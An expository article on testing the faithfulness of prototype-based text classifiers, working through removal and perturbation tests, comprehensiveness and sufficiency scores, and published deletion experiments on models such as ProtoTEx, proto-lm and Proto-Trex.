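# Removal and perturbation tests of prototypes in text classifiers

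## How a prototype text classifier predicts, and where it can be tested

A prototype text classifier is a neural network that assigns a text to a class (positive or negative review, propaganda or not) by comparing it with a set of learned examples called prototypes. Each prototype is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a typical training text. Along with its prediction, the classifier outputs the closest or most influential prototypes as real sentences from the training data. A person can then interpret a positive prediction to mean that the review resembles positive reviews in the training data.

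Many explanation methods for neural networks are post hoc. They probe a finished model from outside, and the explanation they produce may not match what happened inside it. The appeal of a prototype classifier is that comparing the text with the examples is itself a step in the calculation. Designers therefore tend to present the explanation as accurate by construction. Researchers have tested this claim by removing a prototype or some words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Most of the direct experiments date from 2021 to 2023, but designers still make the claim. *ProtoSiTex* (2025), a design for texts that carry several labels at once, is also presented as giving faithful explanations based on prototypes.

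### One review, from words to label

Suppose a classifier has to label the movie review "Warm and funny, though the ending drags" as positive or negative. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, trained a classifier for this task with ten prototypes. The table below uses four of their prototype sentences, which are enough to show the arithmetic. The review and all the numbers are made up.

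First an encoder, a language model such as BERT that has already learned from large amounts of text, turns the review into a vector. The classifier then computes the similarity between this vector and each prototype. A common choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Each prototype also has a class weight for every class. Similarity times class weight is the prototype's contribution to that class, and the contributions add up to the raw score of the class, its logit:

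logit(class) = sum over all prototypes of (similarity × class weight)

| Prototype sentence | Class | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a real winner – smart, funny, subtle, and resonant" | positive | 0.80 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| "an enthralling, entertaining feature" | positive | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| "dull, lifeless, and amateurishly assembled" | negative | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
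| "stale, futile scenario" | negative | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In this simplified example, each prototype has a weight of zero for the opposite class, so the positive logit is 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 and the negative logit is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probability of "positive" is e^3.6 / (e^3.6 + e^1.4), or about 0.90.

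The most similar prototype need not be the most influential one, so anyone who deletes "the top prototype" has to specify the measure used to rank prototypes. Friedrich and colleagues report an example in which the input is a restaurant review praising the good food and kind service. Among the four prototypes with the largest contributions, the most similar had a similarity of 0.90 and a class weight of 1.21, for a contribution of 1.10. The least similar of the four, a review that calls the place a "great hidden gem" and mentions neither food nor service, had a similarity of 0.52, but its class weight of 8.07 gave it the largest contribution, 4.20.

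### Four designs

Four models supply most of the evidence on text. Proto-Trex (Friedrich and colleagues) puts a prototype layer on top of existing language models and lets users replace prototypes they find unhelpful. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) detects propaganda in news sentences with 20 prototypes, one of which stands for all text without propaganda. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) divides a much larger set, up to 1,400 prototypes in its trials, equally among the classes and adds an attention layer that weights the input words before the comparison with prototypes. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) adapts a 2019 image classifier and trains its similarity measure to give more weight to the vector dimensions that matter for the task.

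All four follow the scheme above, but they differ in ways that affect how a test should be interpreted. ProtoTEx passes squared distances to its final layer, where the others pass similarities, so a lower number means a closer match. It also sets that layer's bias to zero. A bias is a constant that the layer adds to a logit whatever the input, so without one the whole logit comes from the prototypes. Proto-Trex has no bias either. Fanconi and colleagues allow only positive class weights at the end of training, so that no prototype can count against a class. In proto-lm, each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so it can support one label and count against the rest.

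The encoders differ as well. Fanconi and colleagues freeze theirs, so that training touches only the layers after it. The vectors of a frozen, general-purpose encoder hold information for many tasks, of which sentiment is just one, and that is why these researchers needed a weighted similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v*, with a learned weight *w* for each dimension, it is

similarity = Σ w·u·v / ( √(Σ w·u²) × √(Σ w·v²) ),

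where each sum runs over the dimensions. With all weights equal this is ordinary cosine similarity. In ProtoTEx training changes the encoder too, and the prototypes and the vectors of the training texts move towards each other in turns.

### How prototypes are learned, and how each gets a sentence

Prototypes begin as random vectors. Training then adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number whose main term measures labeling errors. With that term alone, prototypes could end up far from any training text, where they would explain nothing. Each design therefore adds terms that keep prototypes close to training texts.

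Das and colleagues use two such terms, one that pulls every prototype towards at least one training text and one that pulls every training text towards at least one prototype. Friedrich and colleagues pull prototypes towards texts of their own class, push them away from other classes, and keep the prototypes apart so that they cover different aspects of a class. According to Fanconi and colleagues, these loss formulas contain mistakes as printed but the published code is correct, so the code is the better starting point for rebuilding Proto-Trex. For each training text, Xie and colleagues pull in the most distant prototypes of its class and push away the nearest prototypes of the other classes.

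A prototype is a list of numbers, and there is no simple way to run the encoder backwards to turn it into a sentence. Designers usually solve this with projection, which replaces the prototype vector with the nearest encoding of a training text. The prototype is then the exact encoding of a sentence people can read. Friedrich and colleagues project once, late in training, and then adjust the final layer to the moved prototypes. Fanconi and colleagues start halfway through their 100 rounds of training, project every fifth round, and hold the prototypes fixed for the last three rounds while the class weights adapt.

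Projection can lower accuracy, because the vector of the nearest real sentence may be less useful for classification than the one it replaces. Friedrich and colleagues projected the prototypes of a Proto-Trex model built on the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and its accuracy on movie reviews fell from 73.6 to 63.5 percent. They judged projection unsuitable for the version of Proto-Trex that compares groups of words instead of whole sentences and left its vectors unchanged, so in that version the nearest training text only approximates the prototype.

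Das and colleagues do not replace the prototype vectors. They rank the training texts by closeness to each prototype and show people the nearest ones. Xie and colleagues use the word "projection", but their formula only assigns a text to each prototype. They then measure the distance between the two, which would be zero after a true replacement. In both models, the sentence readers see is therefore a label for the vector, perhaps a very good one, but the final layer works with something slightly different.

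### Why a transparent final layer does not settle the matter

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

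Das and colleagues argue that prototype explanations are "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. Xie and colleagues argue similarly, because each prototype's exact contribution can be read off. This is right for the final layer. In the worked example, we can see that the first prototype added 2.4 to the positive logit.

But the final layer does not show why the review is similar to "a real winner – smart, funny, subtle, and resonant". A person reading both texts would naturally conclude that the review counted as positive because both praise a film for its humour. However, the similarity of 0.80 came from the encoder, and it could reflect the shared word "funny", the general tone, or the fact that both texts are short. The contribution would be 2.4 in every case. Fanconi and colleagues concede that their network still relies on a black-box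 encoder, and Xie and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework can be no more interpretable than the underlying language model. The problem has already appeared in prototype-based image classifiers, where differences as slight as JPEG compression between training and test images can produce misleading explanations.

A logit sums over every prototype, but a person usually sees only a handful of them. Das and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both showed five training examples per prediction in their user studies. Five prototypes may account for most of a logit if the model has 20, but may not if it has 1,000. Each contribution shown would still be exact, but the explanation could leave out hundreds of prototypes that together determined the prediction.

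Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that researchers must verify with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how much emphasis a language model gives each word. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a user study can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Finally, they ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree, because explanations simplify and some mismatch with the model is inevitable.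 On this view, a single counterexample is weak evidence about whether an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Scoring an explanation by removal

The usual way to put a number on faithfulness in text comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that justify each label. Such a set of words is a rationale, whether a person marks it or a method picks it. The idea is simple enough. If the rationale really drove the prediction, the model should lose confidence without it, and should keep its confidence when it gets nothing else:

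comprehensiveness = p(class | full text) − p(class | text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(class | full text) − p(class | rationale alone)

Both formulas use the class the model predicted for the full text, whether or not that prediction was correct. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better despite the name, because it measures how much the model's probability for that class drops when only the rationale remains.

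Suppose a classifier gives the review "Long, talky and utterly charming" a probability of 0.80 for "positive". The table shows three candidate rationales, again with invented probabilities.

| Rationale | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utterly charming | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| charming | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| long, talky | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

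The first rationale has a negative sufficiency because the model is more confident with only those two words than with the whole review, where "long" and "talky" lower its confidence. The last rationale does badly on both scores. Removing it makes the model more confident in its label, and keeping only it would change the label to "negative".

Sufficiency can also be negative on real data. DeYoung and colleagues report an average of −0.154 for rationales picked by LIME, a post-hoc method, on a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The average covers rationales of different lengths, from the top 1 percent of the words to the top half. A value below zero doesn't prove that a rationale is good, because words chosen at random scored −0.026 on another dataset, of articles about clinical trials. Any such test needs a comparison with random words. On movie reviews, LIME scored 0.187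 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while random words scored 0.058 and 0.330. Only this comparison shows that LIME had found words of some importance to the model.

Both formulas were written for words in the input. The rationale can come from any source, but the source changes what the score means. The score tests the method that extracted the words or, if people marked them, whether the model depends on the same evidence as people do. Xie and colleagues later rewrote the formulas for prototypes, using logits instead of probabilities.

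### Three places to intervene

A removal test can act on the prototype, the prototype sentence or the words of the input, and each intervention tests something different.

Deleting a prototype shows how much the prediction depended on it. The experimenter removes the vector or sets its class weights to zero and leaves the encoder and all other comparisons unchanged, so any change in the prediction can be attributed to that prototype. A large fall in the logit shows that the prototype affected the prediction, but not why the input lay close to it. The result depends on which prototype is deleted. Xie and colleagues rank prototypes by similarity, and the restaurant example shows how much this ranking can differ from one by contribution. The same intervention is used on newer models. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) lists turning a prototype off or up among the ordinary ways to inspect the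 model.

Changing the prototype sentence tests the part of the explanation that people read. The experimenter masks or replaces words in the sentence, encodes the new version and measures its similarity to the input again, to find out which words make the two similar. If the prototype has been projected onto the sentence, this tests the prototype itself, because the prototype is the sentence's encoding. In ProtoTEx and proto-lm, changing the sentence does not change the prototype vector, so the prediction cannot change unless the experimenter replaces that vector with the new encoding. The test then applies to the replacement, not to the original prototype.

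Masking words in the input tests which of them the prediction depended on. The encoder processes the altered text again, so the test covers the part of the model that can't be examined from the final layer. Masking alone reveals nothing about prototypes, since an ordinary classifier with no prototype layer would also lose confidence if "utterly charming" were masked. To connect the masked words to the prototypes, the experimenter has to record the similarities along with the probability. If masking "funny" in the first review lowers the review's similarity to the "real winner" prototype and leaves its similarity to the other three unchanged, there is some reason to think that humour was what the two texts had in common.

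## Deleting prototypes from the final layer: what the arithmetic implies

To test proto-lm, Xie and colleagues deleted prototypes by setting their class weights to zero. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so anyone who knows each prototype's contribution to a logit can calculate how a deletion will change that logit before running the test.

### How far the logit falls

Call the set of deleted prototypes S. Zero weights take the contributions of S out of the logit and leave the rest unchanged, so

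logit without S = logit − contributions of S

Deleting prototypes from the final layer subtracts exactly their contributions from the logit, so deleting any prototype with a positive contribution lowers it. This holds for every text and every encoder, even one that captures only a review's length.

When the final layer is linear, deleting a prototype that contributes positively to a logit always lowers that logit. The fall is therefore no evidence that the explanation makes sense, and it hardly tests whether prototypes affect the prediction. But nobody knows in advance how the contributions are spread. A few prototypes may supply most of the logit, or hundreds may supply a little each, and deleting the top few may or may not change the label.

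The next example has two prototypes for each class, and each prototype has a weight of zero for the opposite class. All the numbers are made up.

| Prototype | Class | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | positive | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C | negative | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| D | negative | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The positive logit is 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8 and the negative logit is 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 1.9 here, so p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.9) = 0.870.

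| Intervention | Positive logit | Negative logit | p(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.8 | 3.9 | 0.870 |
| delete A | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.525 |
| delete B | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.109 |
| delete A and B | 0 | 3.9 | 0.020 |
| keep only A | 1.8 | 0 | 0.858 |
| keep only B | 4.0 | 0 | 0.982 |

Deleting A reduces the gap from 1.9 to 0.1, so the label stays the same. Deleting B removes 4.0, which is more than the whole gap, so the label flips. In any two-class model of this kind, the label flips when a deletion removes more than the gap.

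Effects on the logit add up, so deleting A and B together lowers the logit by 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8. The probability drops from deleting single prototypes can't be added to get the effect of deleting a group. Deleting A alone lowers the probability by 0.345 and deleting B alone lowers it by 0.761, which sum to 1.106, more than the original probability of 0.870.

A small drop can also be misleading. Suppose training had produced two identical copies of B, each with a weight of 2.5, instead of one with a weight of 5. Every prediction would stay the same, but deleting one copy would lower the positive logit by only 2.0 and leave p(positive) at 0.475, compared with 0.109 after deleting the single B. Near-copies do occur. Xie and colleagues found that more prototypes ended up sharing a training text when they made each training text pull in more prototypes during training. A reader would then see the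 same sentence several times, and deleting one prototype would understate how much the model relied on that sentence.

### Two scores with one piece of information

Xie and colleagues adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to prototypes as follows:

Comp = (logit − logit without S) / logit

Suff = (logit − logit with S alone) / logit

All the logits are for the class that the complete model predicted. For each text, S is the k percent of prototypes most similar to it, with k set to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The experimenters repeated the test with the least similar k percent. Dividing the differences by the logit turns them into shares, so a Comp of 0.3 means the deletion removed 30 percent of the logit.

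Let *a* be what S contributes to the predicted class and *r* what the remaining prototypes contribute. The final layer in proto-lm's published formula has no bias, so the full logit is *a* + *r*. Without S it is *r*, and with S alone it is *a*. Putting these into the formulas gives

Comp = a / (a + r)

Suff = r / (a + r)

Comp + Suff = 1

So anyone who knows one score can calculate the other. For prototype B above, Comp is 4.0 / 5.8 = 0.69 and Suff is 1.8 / 5.8 = 0.31. The two scores add up to 1 for each text, so their averages over many texts do too.

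Xie and colleagues report that Comp generally rises and Suff generally falls as k grows, and they present both trends as support for the faithfulness of proto-lm. If they computed the scores as written, the fall in Suff is the rise in Comp with the sign reversed. At k = 50, the most similar half and the least similar half together make up the whole layer, so a single number determines all four scores.

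Readers can also use the identity to check published figures. A bias *b* would stay in the layer after every deletion, and the sum would become 1 − *b*/logit. If a pair of scores doesn't add up to 1, then either the layer had a bias or the experimenters used something other than logits. The second explanation is plausible here because Xie and colleagues describe both scores as changes in the model's "confidence", which usually refers to probabilities.

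Even the rise in Comp needs to be compared with random deletion. If an experimenter picks S at random, every prototype is equally likely to be deleted, so the average share of the logit removed equals the share of prototypes deleted. Deleting a random 10 percent of the prototypes gives an average Comp of 0.10, and deleting a random half gives 0.50. Comp would therefore rise with k even if similarity were unrelated to influence. In the example, deleting one of the four prototypes at random gives an average Comp of 0.25. Deleting A, the most similar prototype, gives 0.31, only slightly above that average, while deleting B gives 0.69.

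The identity fails when probabilities are used in place of logits. The table shows the results of applying the same two formulas to logits and probabilities, and includes C, a prototype of the other class.

| S | Comp (logits) | Suff (logits) | Sum | Comp (probabilities) | Suff (probabilities) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.310 | 0.690 | 1 | 0.397 | 0.013 | 0.410 |
| B | 0.690 | 0.310 | 1 | 0.875 | −0.129 | 0.746 |
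| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.134 | 0.904 | 0.770 |

For the two scores to add up to 1, the value without S and the value with S alone must add up to the full value. Logits meet this condition because they are sums. Probabilities generally do not, because computing them involves exponentials and division by a total that includes the other class. With an empty final layer, for example, both logits are 0, but each of the two classes still has a probability of 0.5.

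The row for A shows the difference most clearly. A supplies less than a third of the positive logit, so its Suff on logits is a poor 0.690. But keeping only A also removes C and D, and a positive logit of 1.8 with a negative logit of 0 gives nearly the same probability as 5.8 with 3.9, so A looks almost perfectly sufficient on probabilities. C contributes nothing to the positive logit, so its Comp on logits is zero, even though deleting it would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.870 to 0.987.

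Probability-based scores therefore carry two pieces of information, but the second partly reflects the removal of prototypes belonging to competing classes. Researchers who report these scores should say which prototypes of other classes they kept.

### When the logit is negative or close to zero

Both formulas divide by the logit, which works only if the logit is well above zero. But a class can have a high probability even when its logit is negative. For example, if the logits are −1 for "positive" and −3 for "negative", softmax gives "positive" a probability of 0.88.

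Suppose one prototype contributes 0.5 to that logit of −1. Deleting it lowers the logit to −1.5, so the prototype supported the prediction. But its Comp is (−1 + 1.5) / −1 = −0.5, which looks like evidence against its importance. A prototype that contributed −0.8 would get a Comp of +0.8 and look like a strong supporter. The negative logit reverses the sign of Comp, but Comp + Suff is still 1, so checking that sum would not reveal the error.

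A logit near zero causes a different problem because it can make Comp and Suff very large. Suppose the supporting prototypes contribute 4.0 and the opposing ones −3.9, for a logit of 0.1. If S is the supporting group, Comp is 40 and Suff is −39. One such text among a hundred would raise the average Comp by 0.4, enough to outweigh the other ninety-nine.

In proto-lm, Xie and colleagues invert the distance, which makes all similarities positive, so only the class weights can make a prototype's contribution negative. With two classes and the starting weights of 1 and −0.5, the predicted class always has a logit above zero. With five classes, one fifth of the prototypes have a weight of 1 for a given class and the other four fifths have a weight of −0.5. The logit of that class is then positive only if the text is, on average, more than twice as similar to the class's own prototypes as to the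 others.

Training moves the weights away from these values, so the calculation doesn't show how many logits in the finished model were negative. But it does show that the danger grows with the number of classes. Xie and colleagues average their scores over four datasets, one of which has five classes, for grades of movie reviews.

Proto-Trex uses cosine similarity by default, but Friedrich and colleagues also tried negative distance, which gives a perfect match a score of 0 and everything else a score below 0. With a positive class weight, a prototype that doesn't match the text perfectly then lowers the logit of its own class, and it does so more the less it resembles the text. Deleting the prototype sets its contribution to 0, the same as a perfect match, so the logit rises. An experimenter who expected the logit to fall would conclude that the prototype had counted against its own class.

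Instead of dividing, it is safer to use the change in the logit gap between the predicted class and the next-highest class. This change is easy to calculate, stays meaningful when logits are negative, and shows directly whether the label will flip. In the example, deleting A shrinks the gap by 1.8, deleting B shrinks it by 4.0, and deleting C widens it by 2.4.

### Ranking by similarity or by contribution

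In the example, A is the prototype most similar to the text, but B contributes more than twice as much to the positive logit. If we show people A as the main reason for the prediction, we are showing them the wrong prototype. If we delete A as "the top prototype", the label stays the same, and we might conclude that the model does not depend much on its top prototype.

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, found this error in both ProtoTEx and proto-lm. The designers of both models describe the prototypes they show as the most influential, but choose them by similarity to the text and ignore the class weights. The criticism is somewhat more credible because all three designers of proto-lm are among the paper's four authors. The four argue that because the final layer multiplies similarity by weight, a ranking that leaves out the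 weight can't reflect how the model reached its prediction. Their constructed example, in which a large weight makes the less similar prototype more influential, shows that the ranking can fail but not how often it does.

Friedrich and colleagues had avoided the error four years earlier by ranking prototypes by contribution, as in their restaurant example.

The remedy, which Koulogeorge and colleagues call Faithful Retrieval, has two rules:

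1. Choose the prototypes with the largest contributions to the predicted class.
2. Allow only positive class weights.

ProtoTEx and proto-lm apply the second rule differently. ProtoTEx replaces every negative weight with zero each time the model runs, including during training. After training, proto-lm sets to zero every weight that connects a prototype to a class other than its own. Strictly speaking, then, the weights are zero or above.

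The right ranking for a deletion test depends on what the experimenter wants to know. To measure how far the model relies on a few prototypes, the experimenter should rank them by contribution. Deleting the top contributors removes at least as much of the logit as deleting any other set of the same size, so ranking by similarity gives a Comp that is never higher and often lower, as long as the logit is positive. If anything, the error of ranking by similarity made proto-lm look less dependent on a few prototypes than it was. But to test whether the explanation shown to people was good, the experimenter has to delete the prototypes they saw. Xie and colleagues both showed people the most similar prototypes and deleted the most similar ones, so their test at least matches their explanation.

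Koulogeorge and colleagues object to that test for another reason: it doesn't use the training sentences shown to readers. They expect Comp and Suff to become valid measures once each prototype vector is the exact encoding of its sentence. That would fix the mismatch between vector and sentence, but on logits, Comp and Suff would still add up to 1, and deleting a contribution would still lower the logit by that contribution.

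The remedy can also reduce accuracy. Koulogeorge and colleagues combined Faithful Retrieval with projection and compared each model with its original version on up to five tasks. Proto-lm gained slightly on average, while ProtoTEx lost about 3 percentage points. The largest drop, from 77.6 to 63.1 percent, was for ProtoTEx on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Because the comparison tests both changes together, it does not show how much of the loss came from the limit on weights.

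Even a correct list of the top contributors may not be enough to explain a label. Soria, Chihani and colleagues, in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that explanations of this kind are sometimes misleading. The worked example suggests one way this can happen. A second review could have the same similarities to A and B as the first, but similarities of 0.9 to C and 0.8 to D. A and B would again contribute 5.8 to "positive", but the negative logit would be 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0, so the label would be "negative". Someone who sees only A and B and their exact contributions therefore can't tell which label the model gave.

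### Why negative weights blur the ranking

When class weights can be negative, a prototype can favor one class by lowering the score of a competing class. Koulogeorge and colleagues call this negative reasoning, where the model may choose a class because the text clearly does not belong to the others. They show how it confuses the ranking in a ProtoTEx model with five prototypes.

The same problem appears in the worked example if A's weight for "negative" is changed from 0 to −4 while its weight for "positive" stays at 2. A then adds 1.8 to the positive logit and subtracts 3.6 from the negative one. The logits are 5.8 and 0.3, and p(positive) is 0.996.

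| Prototype | Contribution to "positive" | Contribution to "negative" | Effect on the gap | p(positive) after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | −3.6 | 5.4 | 0.525 |
| B | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.818 |

B still contributes the most to the predicted class, but deleting A now does far more damage because it lowers the positive logit and also raises the negative one back to 3.9. The right order comes from ranking the prototypes by how much deleting each one changes the gap between the two logits, since neither column of contributions is enough alone.

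Allowing only positive weights removes this confusion, but it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Adding 3 to both of A's original weights makes them 5 for "positive" and 3 for "negative". This raises both logits equally for any text, so no prediction changes. For this text, A now contributes 4.5 to the positive logit, more than B's 4.0, so Faithful Retrieval would show A first. But A's contribution has grown only because A now supports both classes. Deleting A still gives a probability of 0.525, and deleting B still gives 0.109.

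This problem doesn't affect the proto-lm version of the remedy, because each prototype keeps a weight only for its own class. In ProtoTEx, prototypes have no assigned class, so one prototype can have positive weights for several classes. A ranking that works in both models multiplies a prototype's similarity by the difference between its weights for the predicted class and the closest rival class. This gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 4.0 both before and after the change, and it doesn't require the weights to be positive.

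ProtoTEx's final layer receives distances, so a positive weight raises a class's logit as the text moves *away* from the prototype. In the version that Koulogeorge and colleagues describe, the distances are raw and all weights are zero or above. If two prototypes have equal positive weights and lie at distances of 2 and 10, the one at 10 contributes more, and Faithful Retrieval would present the least similar prototype as the main reason. The model could still classify well based on which prototypes a text is far from, but that is again negative reasoning, now with positive weights. Koulogeorge and colleagues suggest that ProtoTEx lost accuracy because its prototypes have no assigned class, but the sign of the distance may be another reason.

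In the original ProtoTEx, Das and colleagues normalize the distances before the final layer, which centres them on zero. A prototype closer than average therefore has a negative value, and a positive weight gives it a negative contribution. Deleting a prototype has the same effect as placing it at an average distance. An experimenter has to check whether a higher number means a closer match before applying any rule about the sign of the weights.

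Proto-Trex also prevents negative weights, but the formula Friedrich and colleagues print for this takes the minimum of the weight and zero, which would rule out positive weights instead. Their own examples include positive weights, so the code must do the opposite.

### Deleting from one side only

The largest contributions to a predicted class usually come from prototypes of that class, so a test that deletes the top few removes support for that class and leaves support for the other classes unchanged. When A and B are both deleted, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 rather than becoming uncertain, because the only evidence left is C and D.

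One-sided deletion can push accuracy well below 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing on a balanced two-class dataset. If a model is right on 82 percent of the texts and a deletion flips every label, it will be right on 18 percent, because only the texts it previously got wrong are now labelled correctly. When Fanconi and colleagues deleted the top prototypes from a two-class model, accuracy fell far below 50 percent, as expected from this effect. Such a result shows that the remaining prototypes favour the other class, not that the deleted ones held more information than a model needs to beat chance.

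Negative weights strengthen the shift toward the other class. In the modified example, deleting A lowered the positive logit by 1.8 and also raised the negative logit by 3.6. The same can happen in Proto-lm because its prototypes have negative weights for other classes. With more than two classes, the lost probability goes mostly to whichever class has the highest remaining logit, so the new label may depend more on the competing classes than on the deleted prototypes.

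Keeping only the top prototypes biases the result in the opposite direction. With A alone, the model still predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.858, and with B alone it is more confident than it was with all four. In a two-class model with positive similarities, where each prototype has a positive weight for its own class and zero for the other, any prototype of the predicted class reproduces the label on its own, so an unchanged label doesn't show how much that prototype contributed to the original prediction.

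One control is to delete prototypes from both classes. Deleting B alone lowers p(positive) to 0.109, but deleting both B and C, the largest contributor to the other class, leaves logits of 1.8 and 1.5 and a probability of 0.574. Deleting the most similar prototype of each class, A and C, leaves logits of 4.0 and 1.5, and the probability rises to 0.924. Another control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen prototypes from the predicted class. This also shifts the result away from that class, so any additional fall after deleting the top prototypes comes from the ranking.

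## What happens when an input's top prototypes are deleted

Whether the label survives a deletion depends on how the trained model spreads its contributions across prototypes and how wide a gap it leaves between the classes. Neither can be worked out by arithmetic alone, so the question has to be tested by experiment. Friedrich and colleagues, Fanconi and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues each did this, choosing the prototypes to delete separately for each text and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

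| | Proto-Trex | Model of Fanconi and colleagues | proto-lm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | movie reviews | movie reviews | movie reviews and sentence pairs |
| Prototypes in the model | 10 | 20 | 100 to 1,400 across trials |
| Deleted per text | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent |
| Measure | accuracy | accuracy | Comp and Suff |
| Comparison | none | none | least similar prototypes |

### One prototype out of ten

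Friedrich and colleagues tested four versions of Proto-Trex, each with five prototypes per class, on short movie reviews. Two versions use SBERT, a variant of BERT that encodes a whole sentence as one vector. The other two use the language model GPT-2 and compare groups of words. One version in each pair is interactive, meaning that people have revised its prototypes. For each review, the researchers deleted the top explanation, presumably the prototype with the largest contribution, since that is how they rank prototypes elsewhere.

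| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.05 | 69.66 | 10.39 |
| SBERT, interactive | 80.24 | 70.76 | 9.48 |
| GPT-2 | 84.57 | 49.91 | 34.66 |
| GPT-2, interactive | 84.80 | 55.74 | 29.06 |

The figures are means of five runs. Friedrich and colleagues call the decrease "drastic" and take it to confirm that the prototypes contribute faithfully to the classification. That description is accurate for GPT-2 but overstates the decrease for SBERT, as the flipped labels show.

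A flip can also correct a wrong label, so the fall in accuracy equals the correct labels lost minus those gained. SBERT's accuracy fell 10.39 points from 80.05. It therefore lost 13 percent of its correct labels if no wrong labels were corrected, and 38 percent if all of them were. At least 62 percent of its correct labels stayed the same without the example presented as the main reason for the prediction. For GPT-2, the same calculation gives a loss of 41 to 59 percent.

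Deletion doesn't make a model predict at random, so GPT-2's near-chance accuracy of 49.91 percent doesn't show that it had learned nothing beyond its top prototype. Labels may have flipped in both classes, or accuracy may have collapsed in only one. The figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative reviews, and a model that calls every review negative scores exactly 50 percent. That could happen if positive predictions depended on a single prototype while negative ones had several others to support them. Separate accuracies for the two classes would show which happened, but Friedrich and colleagues report only the average.

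In the one example that allows a comparison, a restaurant review, GPT-2 relied less on its top prototype than SBERT did. The top prototype supplied 38 percent of the sum of the three largest contributions with GPT-2 (7.37, 6.80 and 5.03) and 54 percent with SBERT. This suggests that heavier reliance on one prototype doesn't explain GPT-2's larger fall. Perhaps GPT-2 leaves a narrower gap between the classes relative to its contributions, so that losing one prototype more often flips the label. However, the published results don't include the gaps, and a single restaurant review is weak evidence about movie reviews.

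SBERT's smaller fall may be partly due to overlapping prototypes. In the restaurant model, Friedrich and colleagues found that any two clearly negative prototypes had a similarity above 0.5. A complaint close to one of them will often be fairly close to the others too, and these can keep the label from changing when the first is deleted.

Both interactive versions lost less accuracy than the originals, 0.9 points less with SBERT and 5.6 points less with GPT-2. Revising prototypes by hand might make a model less dependent on any one of them. But Friedrich and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the intact models, and accuracy after a deletion may vary much more from run to run.

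### Up to three prototypes out of twenty

Fanconi and colleagues used the same kind of movie reviews, and both studies share a prototype sentence that begins "plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". Their model has ten prototypes per class. Judging by the accuracies they report for different encoders, the version they tested also uses SBERT. They report the deletions in an appendix on the training loss.

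| Prototypes deleted | Accuracy (%) | Correct labels flipped, at least | Correct labels flipped, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.46 | – | – |
| 1 | 80.16 | 3% | 24% |
| 2 | 62.15 | 25% | 46% |
| 3 | 27.89 | 66% | 87% |

Fanconi and colleagues write in the text that accuracy falls to 27.89 percent when the top two prototypes are deleted, but their table gives that figure for three deletions. The table is more likely to be right, because its column for zero deletions matches the accuracy they report elsewhere for the intact model, and the other columns follow in order.

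They also don't say explicitly that they picked the top prototypes separately for each review, but the drop to 28 percent accuracy means they almost certainly did. If they had deleted the same three positive prototypes every time, the model would at worst have called every review negative, and it would still have been right half the time on a balanced dataset. Accuracy can fall to 28 percent only if the deletions turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive.

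The bounds in the table are wide, but the true figures probably lie towards the upper end. A model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so its wrong labels should flip at least as easily as its correct ones. If they do, at least 84 percent of the correct labels flipped after three deletions. Counting the flips would have made this assumption unnecessary. It would also have been more informative than the change in accuracy after one deletion, which was only 2.3 points. Almost a quarter of the correct labels could have flipped at that stage, because wrong labels that became correct would have hidden most of the loss.

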